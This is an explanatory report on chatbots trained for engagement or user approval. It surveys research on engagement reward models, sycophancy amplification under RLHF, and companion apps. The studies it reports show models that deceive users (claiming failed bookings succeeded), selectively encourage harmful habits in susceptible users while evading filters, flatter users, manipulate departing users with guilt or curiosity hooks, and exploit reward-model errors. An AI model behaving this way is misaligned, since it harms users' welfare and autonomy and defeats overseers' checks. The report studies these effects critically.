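# AI Designed for Engagement or Flattery: Effects on Attention, Autonomy and Human Relationships

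## What engagement, flattery and dependence mean in AI products

An AI chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some companies sell chatbots as general assistants, with well-known examples including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others present them as friends, partners or fictional characters, and employers buy them to do work that staff used to do. Whoever builds or buys a chatbot has to decide what counts as success. A company may count the hours people spend with it, the ratings users give its answers, or the number of workers it can replace. These are all easier to measure than whether users are better off, and developers can train and redesign the chatbot until the chosen number rises.

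Engagement and benefit to the user often go together. People who keep using a product usually have a reason, and economists ordinarily treat choices as decent evidence of what benefits the chooser. But someone can prefer the flattering answer every time and still be worse off for acting on it, or open an app every night and wish they didn't. The central question is when giving people what they choose fails to benefit them.

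### The main terms

*Engagement* is how much people use a product, which companies measure in time, messages sent or days active. If a man asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and is still typing forty minutes later because each reply ended with another suggestion, his engagement is high whether or not he cooks anything. *Engagement optimisation* means training or designing a system to increase such a measure. *Retention* is the share of users still active a set number of days after their first use. If 100 people first use an app on 1 March and 30 of them open it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 30%.

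A chatbot can have short sessions and high retention if, for example, it settles a tax question in two minutes and people reopen it every week. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as a sign of usefulness. That inference is reasonable but weak, because people also return out of habit and retention figures count both kinds of return the same way.

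*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or their interests warrant. In one example from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a user plans to quit a job tomorrow with nothing lined up, and the model replies that this "sounds like the right call". In another, a user describes a quarrel with a partner, and the model declares the absent partner to be in the wrong after hearing only one side. To detect sycophancy, Anthropic's researchers checked whether the model pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) instead defines sycophancy by motive, as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The first definition, based on behaviour, is easier to use because a reader can apply it to a transcript without knowing how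 the developers trained the model. Under either definition, warmth and agreement are not sycophantic in themselves, since the user is sometimes right.

*Emotional dependence* means needing a chatbot for comfort or stability and feeling distress when it is unavailable or changed. Someone who chats with an app before bed every night may simply enjoy it, but if they cannot sleep when the service is down, they depend on it. How a person reacts to losing the chatbot is therefore a better test of dependence than how often they use it.

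The last two terms are harder to establish because both involve a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Overreliance* is accepting or seeking AI help when one's own judgement, or another person's, would be better, as when a parent gives a child the dose a chatbot suggested without reading the label on the bottle. *Displacement* is giving AI time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to other people. For example, a woman who used to ring her sister after a bad day now tells a chatbot instead.

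A chatbot displaces no one if the user had no one else to turn to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 US adults who already used general chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, through interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months. For most of them, the chatbot had not replaced anyone. They used it when a therapist was unavailable, or for conversations that seemed too small to bother a friend with. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a discounted rate. What looks like overreliance may be the use of the only help available. Eighteen volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts show that heavy use alone does not establish overreliance.

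### How developers build a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting network can continue almost any passage but is unreliable in conversation. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, since documents often contain such lists.

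Next, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and fine-tune the network to produce similar responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), both people and existing models write these examples.

Examples can't cover every case, so developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The chatbot then generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure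 makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This shifts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model predicts people will rate highly, and nobody needs to check whether the advice worked.

In practice, companies combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. It also says that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

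Before releasing a candidate model, OpenAI runs it on standard test sets, has staff talk to it at length, and tests it for dangerous behaviour. It then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, it releases the new version to everyone. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

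A commercial measure can shape a chatbot in two ways. Developers can include it in the reward signals, so that training pushes the model towards it directly, or they can leave it out of training and use it to choose which candidate to release. The second way is slower, but a company that always releases the version with the better usage figures will, over many rounds, end up with a product that suits those figures, even if nobody intended it. User approval influenced a GPT-4o update in both ways. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 after test users liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

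### Three design targets and who pays for them

The most familiar target is more use, and its value to a company depends on who pays. Advertisers pay for each advertisement that people see or click, so a service funded by advertising earns more from every extra minute. A subscriber pays a flat fee, often around $20 a month, while each additional message adds to the company's computing costs. From a narrow accounting point of view, the ideal subscriber renews for years and hardly writes anything. OpenAI describes its own incentive in roughly these terms, saying that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want more from it and subscribe long term. Subscriptions weaken the motive to lengthen conversations but not the motive to make a product hard to give up, which may be the more worrying of the two for an app that sells companionship.

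Companies earn no money directly from users' approval, but it helps them predict early whether users will stay. Ratings arrive within seconds, whereas renewals take months, and people who dislike one chatbot can switch to another in a minute. According to Georgetown Law's brief, companies have an incentive to build products that users enjoy, and one way to do so is to make the chatbot agreeable. Approval is probably the target closest to users' interests in most ordinary cases, since a wrong or useless answer tends to get a thumbs-down, and this is part of why its failures are hard to spot.

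When an AI product is designed to reduce the number of workers, the buyer is an employer, who pays the AI company part of the wages saved through licences or usage fees. A firm that installs a customer-service bot may judge it by the proportion of callers who never reach a person. The argument that people choose these products is weaker here, because neither the callers nor the staff chose the bot. The characteristic harm is also different. It is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the tasks that would provide practice. A junior accountant whose software reconciles every ledger may never learn to notice when a ledger is wrong.

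The same model can serve all three targets in different products, so it is hard to judge whether a model is "designed for engagement" without knowing who deployed it and how they make money.

### From scarce attention to artificial company

Much of this rests on the economic idea that attention is scarce, which predates AI products. In a 1971 essay on organisations, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon observed that information consumes the attention of those who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He also concluded, in a point people quote less often, that a new information system helps an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out, leaving people with less to attend to. By that standard, a good assistant saves its user's time.

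In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that, as Vecchione and colleagues note, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects a patient's words back. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and turned the sentence into a question. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA had no reward model, usage targets or revenue, so people's readiness to confide in a machine does not depend on commercial tuning, and one should be careful about blaming every attachment to a chatbot on its maker's metrics. But commercial tuning can strengthen that readiness at scale, on purpose or by accident.

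Social media companies developed the methods for increasing engagement. Facebook began to rank posts in its feed by predicting what each user would react to, and in 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that they only clicked. Both companies constantly ran A/B tests on the results. These systems could only choose among things other people had made, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one reader.

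Companion apps, whose chatbots appear as a friend, partner or character, brought the two lines together. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples, and some of their users became strongly attached. But people also use general assistants this way, and *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". The shift can be gradual. Most participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had started with work, school assignments or planning, and came to discuss relationships and distress without deciding to. One realised this only after wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

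### How many people use chatbots for advice and company

About half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The most common uses are searching for information and doing tasks at work. Personal uses are much less common. Among all adults, 20% use chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). One in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among Americans aged 13 to 17, 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation as of autumn 2025, according to Pew's *How Teens Use and View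 AI* (2026).

Other surveys have found much higher numbers than Pew's. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Differences in age and country explain some of the gap, and question wording probably explains some too.

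The Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) defines "AI companion users" broadly enough to include 27% of American adult internet users. People qualified if they had used AI in any one of seven ways in the past six months. One of the seven was amusing oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

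The shares are smaller still when messages or conversations are counted instead of people. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations up to mid-2025, found that about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, and 11% were "expressing", a category that covers personal reflection and play. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Anthropic's researchers classed roughly 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money. Relationships made up 12% of those requests, or under 1% of all conversations. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2025 ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but that ranking drew on posts in online forums, and the conversation records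 do not support it. A small share of messages can still come from a sizeable share of people. Someone can ask about recipes every day and about a failing marriage twice a year, and the two conversations about the marriage may matter more than all the rest.

Most companion users in the Elon survey were also content with what they were using. After an exchange, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better, while 16% felt worse, and 59% would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, while 11% preferred AI. But 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, 27% that it sometimes wanted to keep them talking, and 6% that it sometimes discouraged them from talking with other people. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 24% said they would miss it a lot. A fifth had asked an AI whether their own use of AI was healthy.

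## How chatbots are built to keep people talking

Some companion users in the Elon survey felt that their chatbot wanted to keep them talking. Developers can make a chatbot behave this way without it wanting anything. They choose a measure of how long people talk, work out which replies tend to raise it, and have the chatbot send more of those. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, did this in 2023 and published its method along with the conversations it had used. The models are long out of date, but few companies have described so openly how a usage figure shapes what a chatbot writes.

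### Turning conversation length into a reward

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to raise retention on the Chai app. Each test of thirty-day retention takes thirty days, and every user has to stay on the same model throughout, so the team chose a quicker measure, mean conversation length, which is the average number of messages a user sends in one session. They assumed that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and be more likely to come back.

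The team needed a rating for each reply, because an average over sessions can't guide a chatbot's choice of what to write next. Paying people to rate millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the team used users' behaviour to label replies without anyone having to read or rate them. A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it, where K is a number the team picks. In a chat with N exchanges, reply number i gets the label y = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and y = 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed formula puts reply N − K + 1 in both groups, but under the paper's definition in words it belongs only in the y = 0 group.)

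For example, a woman might come home angry with her manager, send a companion app five messages about it, get five replies and close the app. With K = 2, a reply counts as engaging if she sends at least two more messages after it, so the first three replies are labelled 1 and the last two are labelled 0. Suppose the third reply was "What else has he done to you?" and the fifth was "It's late. Sleep on it and talk to him tomorrow." The advice would be labelled 0 whether she closed the app because it bored her or because it settled the matter.

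Next, the team trained a reward model on these labels. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which took in the recent conversation and a possible reply and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far)

The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. For each message from a user, GPT-J drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, where N here is the number of drafts, and write it as r* = argmax R(r), meaning the reply r with the highest score, R(r). If four drafts score 0.58, 0.64, 0.71 and 0.83, the user sees only the one that scored 0.83. The method leaves GPT-J unchanged and only chooses among replies it might have produced anyway. Going from four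 drafts to sixteen lengthened conversations by about another 14% but took more computing.

### What Chai's tests found

Chai ran A/B tests in which some users got GPT-J alone and others got GPT-J with a reward model choosing its replies. Each group in the retention tests had at least 10,000 new users. The paper's abstract reports that conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The detailed results support the retention figure, at 30.3% with a margin of 4.5 points, but the largest increases in conversation length are 51% and 54%. These are all relative changes, so if 10% of users were active on day thirty without the reward model, about 13% would be active with it.

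When Irvine and colleagues increased the training set from 62,000 labelled replies to 24 million, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. A company with many users therefore had an advantage that a rival couldn't easily buy, because every conversation on its app supplied more labels.

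One thirty-day test compared three ways of labelling replies, and the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. A reward model that predicted whether the user would keep writing lengthened conversations by 23.6% but raised retention by only 12.1%. Another predicted whether the user would press the "retry" button to ask for a different reply. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject lengthened conversations by just 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A model that combined the two labels lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by the 30.3% already mentioned. Chai's users seem to have come back more for replies that satisfied them than for replies that kept them typing.

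That suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that chats may have been longer partly because they were better. Small models of that generation often gave replies that didn't fit the conversation, and a system that throws away the worst of four drafts will improve the conversation for everybody.

The experiment can't show how large that part is, because the team didn't measure user welfare. They recorded messages, retries, return visits and star ratings of individual replies, but didn't ask whether people felt less lonely, slept worse or regretted the time. They also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average, since a few enormous ones would swing it. This was statistically sensible, but it removed from the main figure the heaviest users, whose welfare one would most want to check. Of the 531,044 conversations on the app on one day in October 2022, half had ten or fewer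 messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1%, or roughly 500, had more than 5,000. Conversation length was also directly linked to revenue, because Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day.

### The same approach at Meta's scale

Meta has since applied a more elaborate version of this approach to the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released between the summer of 2024 and April 2025. The team says it "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Other models predicted what users would do, including whether someone would write again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1. The team used that prediction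 and predicted thumbs-up reactions to choose training examples. Unlike Chai, which only selected among drafts, Meta retrained the chatbot itself, then repeated the cycle with conversations from the new version.

Each release was A/B tested for a week on two measures: breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them if they used them at all). Seven of the eight releases improved on the version before, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Users would probably welcome some of the changes behind these gains. Needless refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the characters kept to their written descriptions far more reliably. Replies also became more positive and less inclined to lecture, which may or may not be good for users. Nie and colleagues assessed their models on engagement, safety and how well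 they followed instructions, so, as with Chai, the results don't show whether users benefited.

One release, version 12, failed even though the reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range. Depth of use fell by 2.9%, and the new version overused emojis. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. Users corrected the company in this case by talking less, but they are much less likely to do so when they enjoy a fault than when it irritates them.

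Training a chatbot towards a different target can make it end conversations instead of prolonging them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant to attract heart-shaped "love" reactions, and the most strongly trained version in their live test received 28% more of them. When they pushed this kind of training too far, the model began to repeat "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the training rewarded the model for saying goodbye. In all of these systems, the chatbot's behaviour closely followed what the training rewarded, including effects that nobody had anticipated.

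### Models that single out susceptible users

Chai and Meta reported averages over thousands or millions of people, and an average can rise while a small group does badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. The study used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than conversation length, but the mechanism would apply to any signal that comes from the user.

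The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and used the updated version in the next round. They set up four kinds of conversation. In one, the user asked for help with a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. In another, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the third, the user asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, the user asked about politics.

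Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that failed bookings had gone through, because admitting the error earned a thumbs-down. It left out the risks when people asked about harmful choices, agreed with extreme political views, and encouraged drug use when users wanted it to.

At first every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in those conversations into "gameable" users, who would approve of a reply that encouraged a harmful habit, and others who preferred honest advice. The opening text of each conversation hinted at the user's character, for example that they were gullible or that they made their own decisions. When only 2% of the users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage those users' habits and gave everyone else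 appropriate advice. If a company tested such a chatbot on 10,000 people, 2% of them gameable, it would encourage harmful habits in 200. The company's satisfaction figures would go up, since those 200 would be pleased too, and a member of staff who tried the chatbot would probably find nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data, meaning examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data, but the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but no version of the filter worked in all of them. In the booking task, the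 model stopped inventing successful bookings and started talking users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, which was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

The experiment involved no real users, which limits what we can conclude about existing products. The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had instructed them to, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly, but they got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times as large. The experiment is best read as showing that training on user feedback can produce selective harm and that ordinary checks can miss it. We don't know how many real users give feedback that can be gamed, though the number would not need to be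 large.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Researchers outside the companies can't see the reward signals, but they can study the chatbots' replies. Replies to goodbyes are useful to examine because the user has just said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

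The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and coded the replies by hand. PolyBuzz responded to 59% of the farewells with emotional manipulation, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average over these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did so. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no advertisements or premium features.

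The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something interesting, or ignored the goodbye. About 13% described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether the replies came from training for engagement, written instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Chai had published a method for selecting replies that prolong conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps. Another possible cause is that users write many of the characters on Character.ai and similar platforms, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user leaves. That can't explain Replika's replies, because Replika offers a single companion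 made by the company. The contrast with Flourish is consistent with business models influencing the replies, but one wellness app is weak evidence.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers recruited 1,161 US adults to chat for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them modelled on the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of these replies in an imagined exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

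| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further seconds spent (average) | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

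All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The curiosity hook produced the "up to 14×" increase in messages cited in the paper's abstract, a multiple that is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and eighty seconds. That is a small effect for one evening, but an app can repeat it every evening.

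In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while enjoyment explained none of the effect of the tactics. Across all five tactics, anger led people to write more messages and more words but did not keep them appreciably longer, as one would expect if they were typing quick rebukes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Participants restated their wish to leave in three-quarters of them and were polite in 43%, sometimes even after the chatbot had pretended to hold them by the arm. One offered to talk again after eight that evening. Less polite participants wrote "weirdo" or told the chatbot that it was about to stop existing.

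Guilt had no measurable effect, but these people had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might respond quite differently to "I need you". In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the effect of the curiosity hook did not differ between those who had chatted for five minutes and those who had chatted for fifteen, so this tactic at least doesn't depend on a long acquaintance.

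As the table shows, needy and coercive replies raised people's intent to quit by 24 points or more, so a company that uses them risks losing customers. The curiosity hook kept people longest and didn't raise that intent at all. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting such manipulation, but participants in his own research did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They apparently noticed something and didn't mind enough to leave. A newer summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive a manipulative intent, so awareness may give some protection. Competition between apps still can't be relied on to remove the hook, because customers tolerate it. However, the ratings of intent come from people reading about an imaginary app, and actual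 cancellations might follow a different pattern.

### Other ways of prolonging use

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for a feature that steers people towards what suits the company. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, applies the idea to conversation. The report covers products including ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Replika, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*. It also lists features that extract personal data or push people to pay. Most of the features that prolong use are also useful, which makes them harder to judge than a message that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

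The most familiar feature is the closing question, such as "Would you like me to...", which may save the user some typing or may start another twenty minutes of conversation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025 and found that some users regarded these offers as a device to maximise engagement. One user with health anxiety described asking for statistics about an illness, receiving them without being questioned, and then spiralling further when the chatbot offered more. However, people who post about a chatbot's flattery are not typical users, and follow-up offers can be useful, as when a travel agent who has booked a flight asks about the hotel. The offers are compatible with OpenAI's stated aim of helping people finish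 what they came for, and only a comparison of versions with and without them would show their effect on conversation length and on users' satisfaction afterwards.

Unprompted messages let the app start a conversation. For example, a user might get a phone notification, written in the character's voice, asking how their job interview went. Users sometimes welcome these messages, as they would a reminder they had asked for, but the company chooses when to send them and gains an active user if the person replies. Meta has tried a similar feature within conversations, in which the model generates a picture without being asked. Nie and colleagues report that breadth of use rose by 2.1% in the release that introduced this feature, though the release also included other improvements.

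A streak is a count of consecutive days of use that returns to zero after a missed day. Duolingo and Snapchat made streaks familiar, and chat apps can easily adopt them. A person on day 200 has a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to say. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996, used a harsher version of the same idea, since its digital creature died if the owner neglected it. Karpas recalls that children and adults became attached to these toys even though they knew the toys weren't alive. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said that such objects "push on our evolutionary buttons", by which she meant that people readily respond to anything that seems to need care.

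A chatbot with memory stores facts from earlier conversations and uses them later. Memory is probably the feature on this list with the most obvious value, because it spares users from explaining their family situation again every time. It also makes switching to a rival product harder, because the new chatbot lacks those facts. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues came to expect continuity from a system that was always available, and noticing their reliance rarely led them to stop. Memory can also supply the kind of personal cue that the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues used to tell its users apart.

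Finally, many companion chatbots claim to have feelings, such as missing the user or being in love. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. These correlations could arise because people who are already attached both talk about love and talk for a long time. Telling users that the feelings aren't real may not weaken the effect much. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the dark patterns report, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that users respond emotionally anyway.

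## How training on user approval produces flattery

Rewarding a chatbot for answers that people like can teach it to flatter them, even if the developer never rewards long conversations or return visits. This happens because people sometimes like to hear that they are right. Training can magnify this preference even if it is weak and doesn't apply to most questions. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of the process, but they still disagree about how much of the flattery in current models comes from ratings and how much comes from earlier training.

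### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

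To see whether ratings could be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. In each pair, a paid rater had picked the more helpful answer. The team used GPT-4 to record how the two answers differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with the first only when the user is wrong.

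The team examined that conflict by having the reward model behind Claude 2 score two answers to each of 266 misconceptions, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and one that corrected them. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the bias, because the team compared the best of 4,096 agreeing drafts with a single curt sentence. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

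More recent work at Meta suggests that raters favor agreement less than many people assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three sets of human comparisons and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and only 1.5 points among annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

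The exceptions are more worrying. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they prefer, so of the three groups they are the most similar to people who click thumbs-up in an app.

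### How a small bias becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why a chatbot trained on raters' choices can agree far more than 60% of the time, even if the raters prefer agreement by only 60 to 40.

Developers who train a chatbot to score well with a reward model usually also penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the ideal case, the trained model follows this formula:

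π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the user's message and y is a possible answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer before this stage of training, and π*(y|x) is the probability afterwards. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, so a small β means heavy optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues invert β, so in their paper a large β means heavy optimisation.) The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

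Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and in 60% of comparisons raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the mistake. A reward model that fits these choices scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Suppose also that the language model agreed with the user 30% of the time before this training, which is odds of 3 to 7. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1.5 and the model agrees about 39% of the time. With β = 0.1, which means heavier optimisation, the multiplier is about 58 and the model agrees about 96% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons. If raters had instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with β = 0.1 would have reduced agreement to less than 1%.

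In practice, agreeing answers don't all get the same score, so the paper's condition for amplification uses averages. For a message that expresses a false belief, M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's possible answers that agree with the user, and M_correct is the average over those that correct the user. Training increases agreement exactly when M_agree is greater than M_correct. Under light optimisation, this means that agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average, but under heavy optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase it even if corrections score higher on average. A similar condition applies to best-of-N selection, the method Chai used, where more drafts mean heavier optimisation.

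Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of drafts, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

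They also propose a correction, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β · ln(M_agree/M_correct))

In the antibiotics example, the penalty is 0.405 for any value of β, and the model continues to agree 30% of the time. Among models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so the penalty preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the ratings.

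The correction doesn't reduce the 30% that was there already. It also needs a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty is optimal but didn't train a model with it. Their theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size.

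### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

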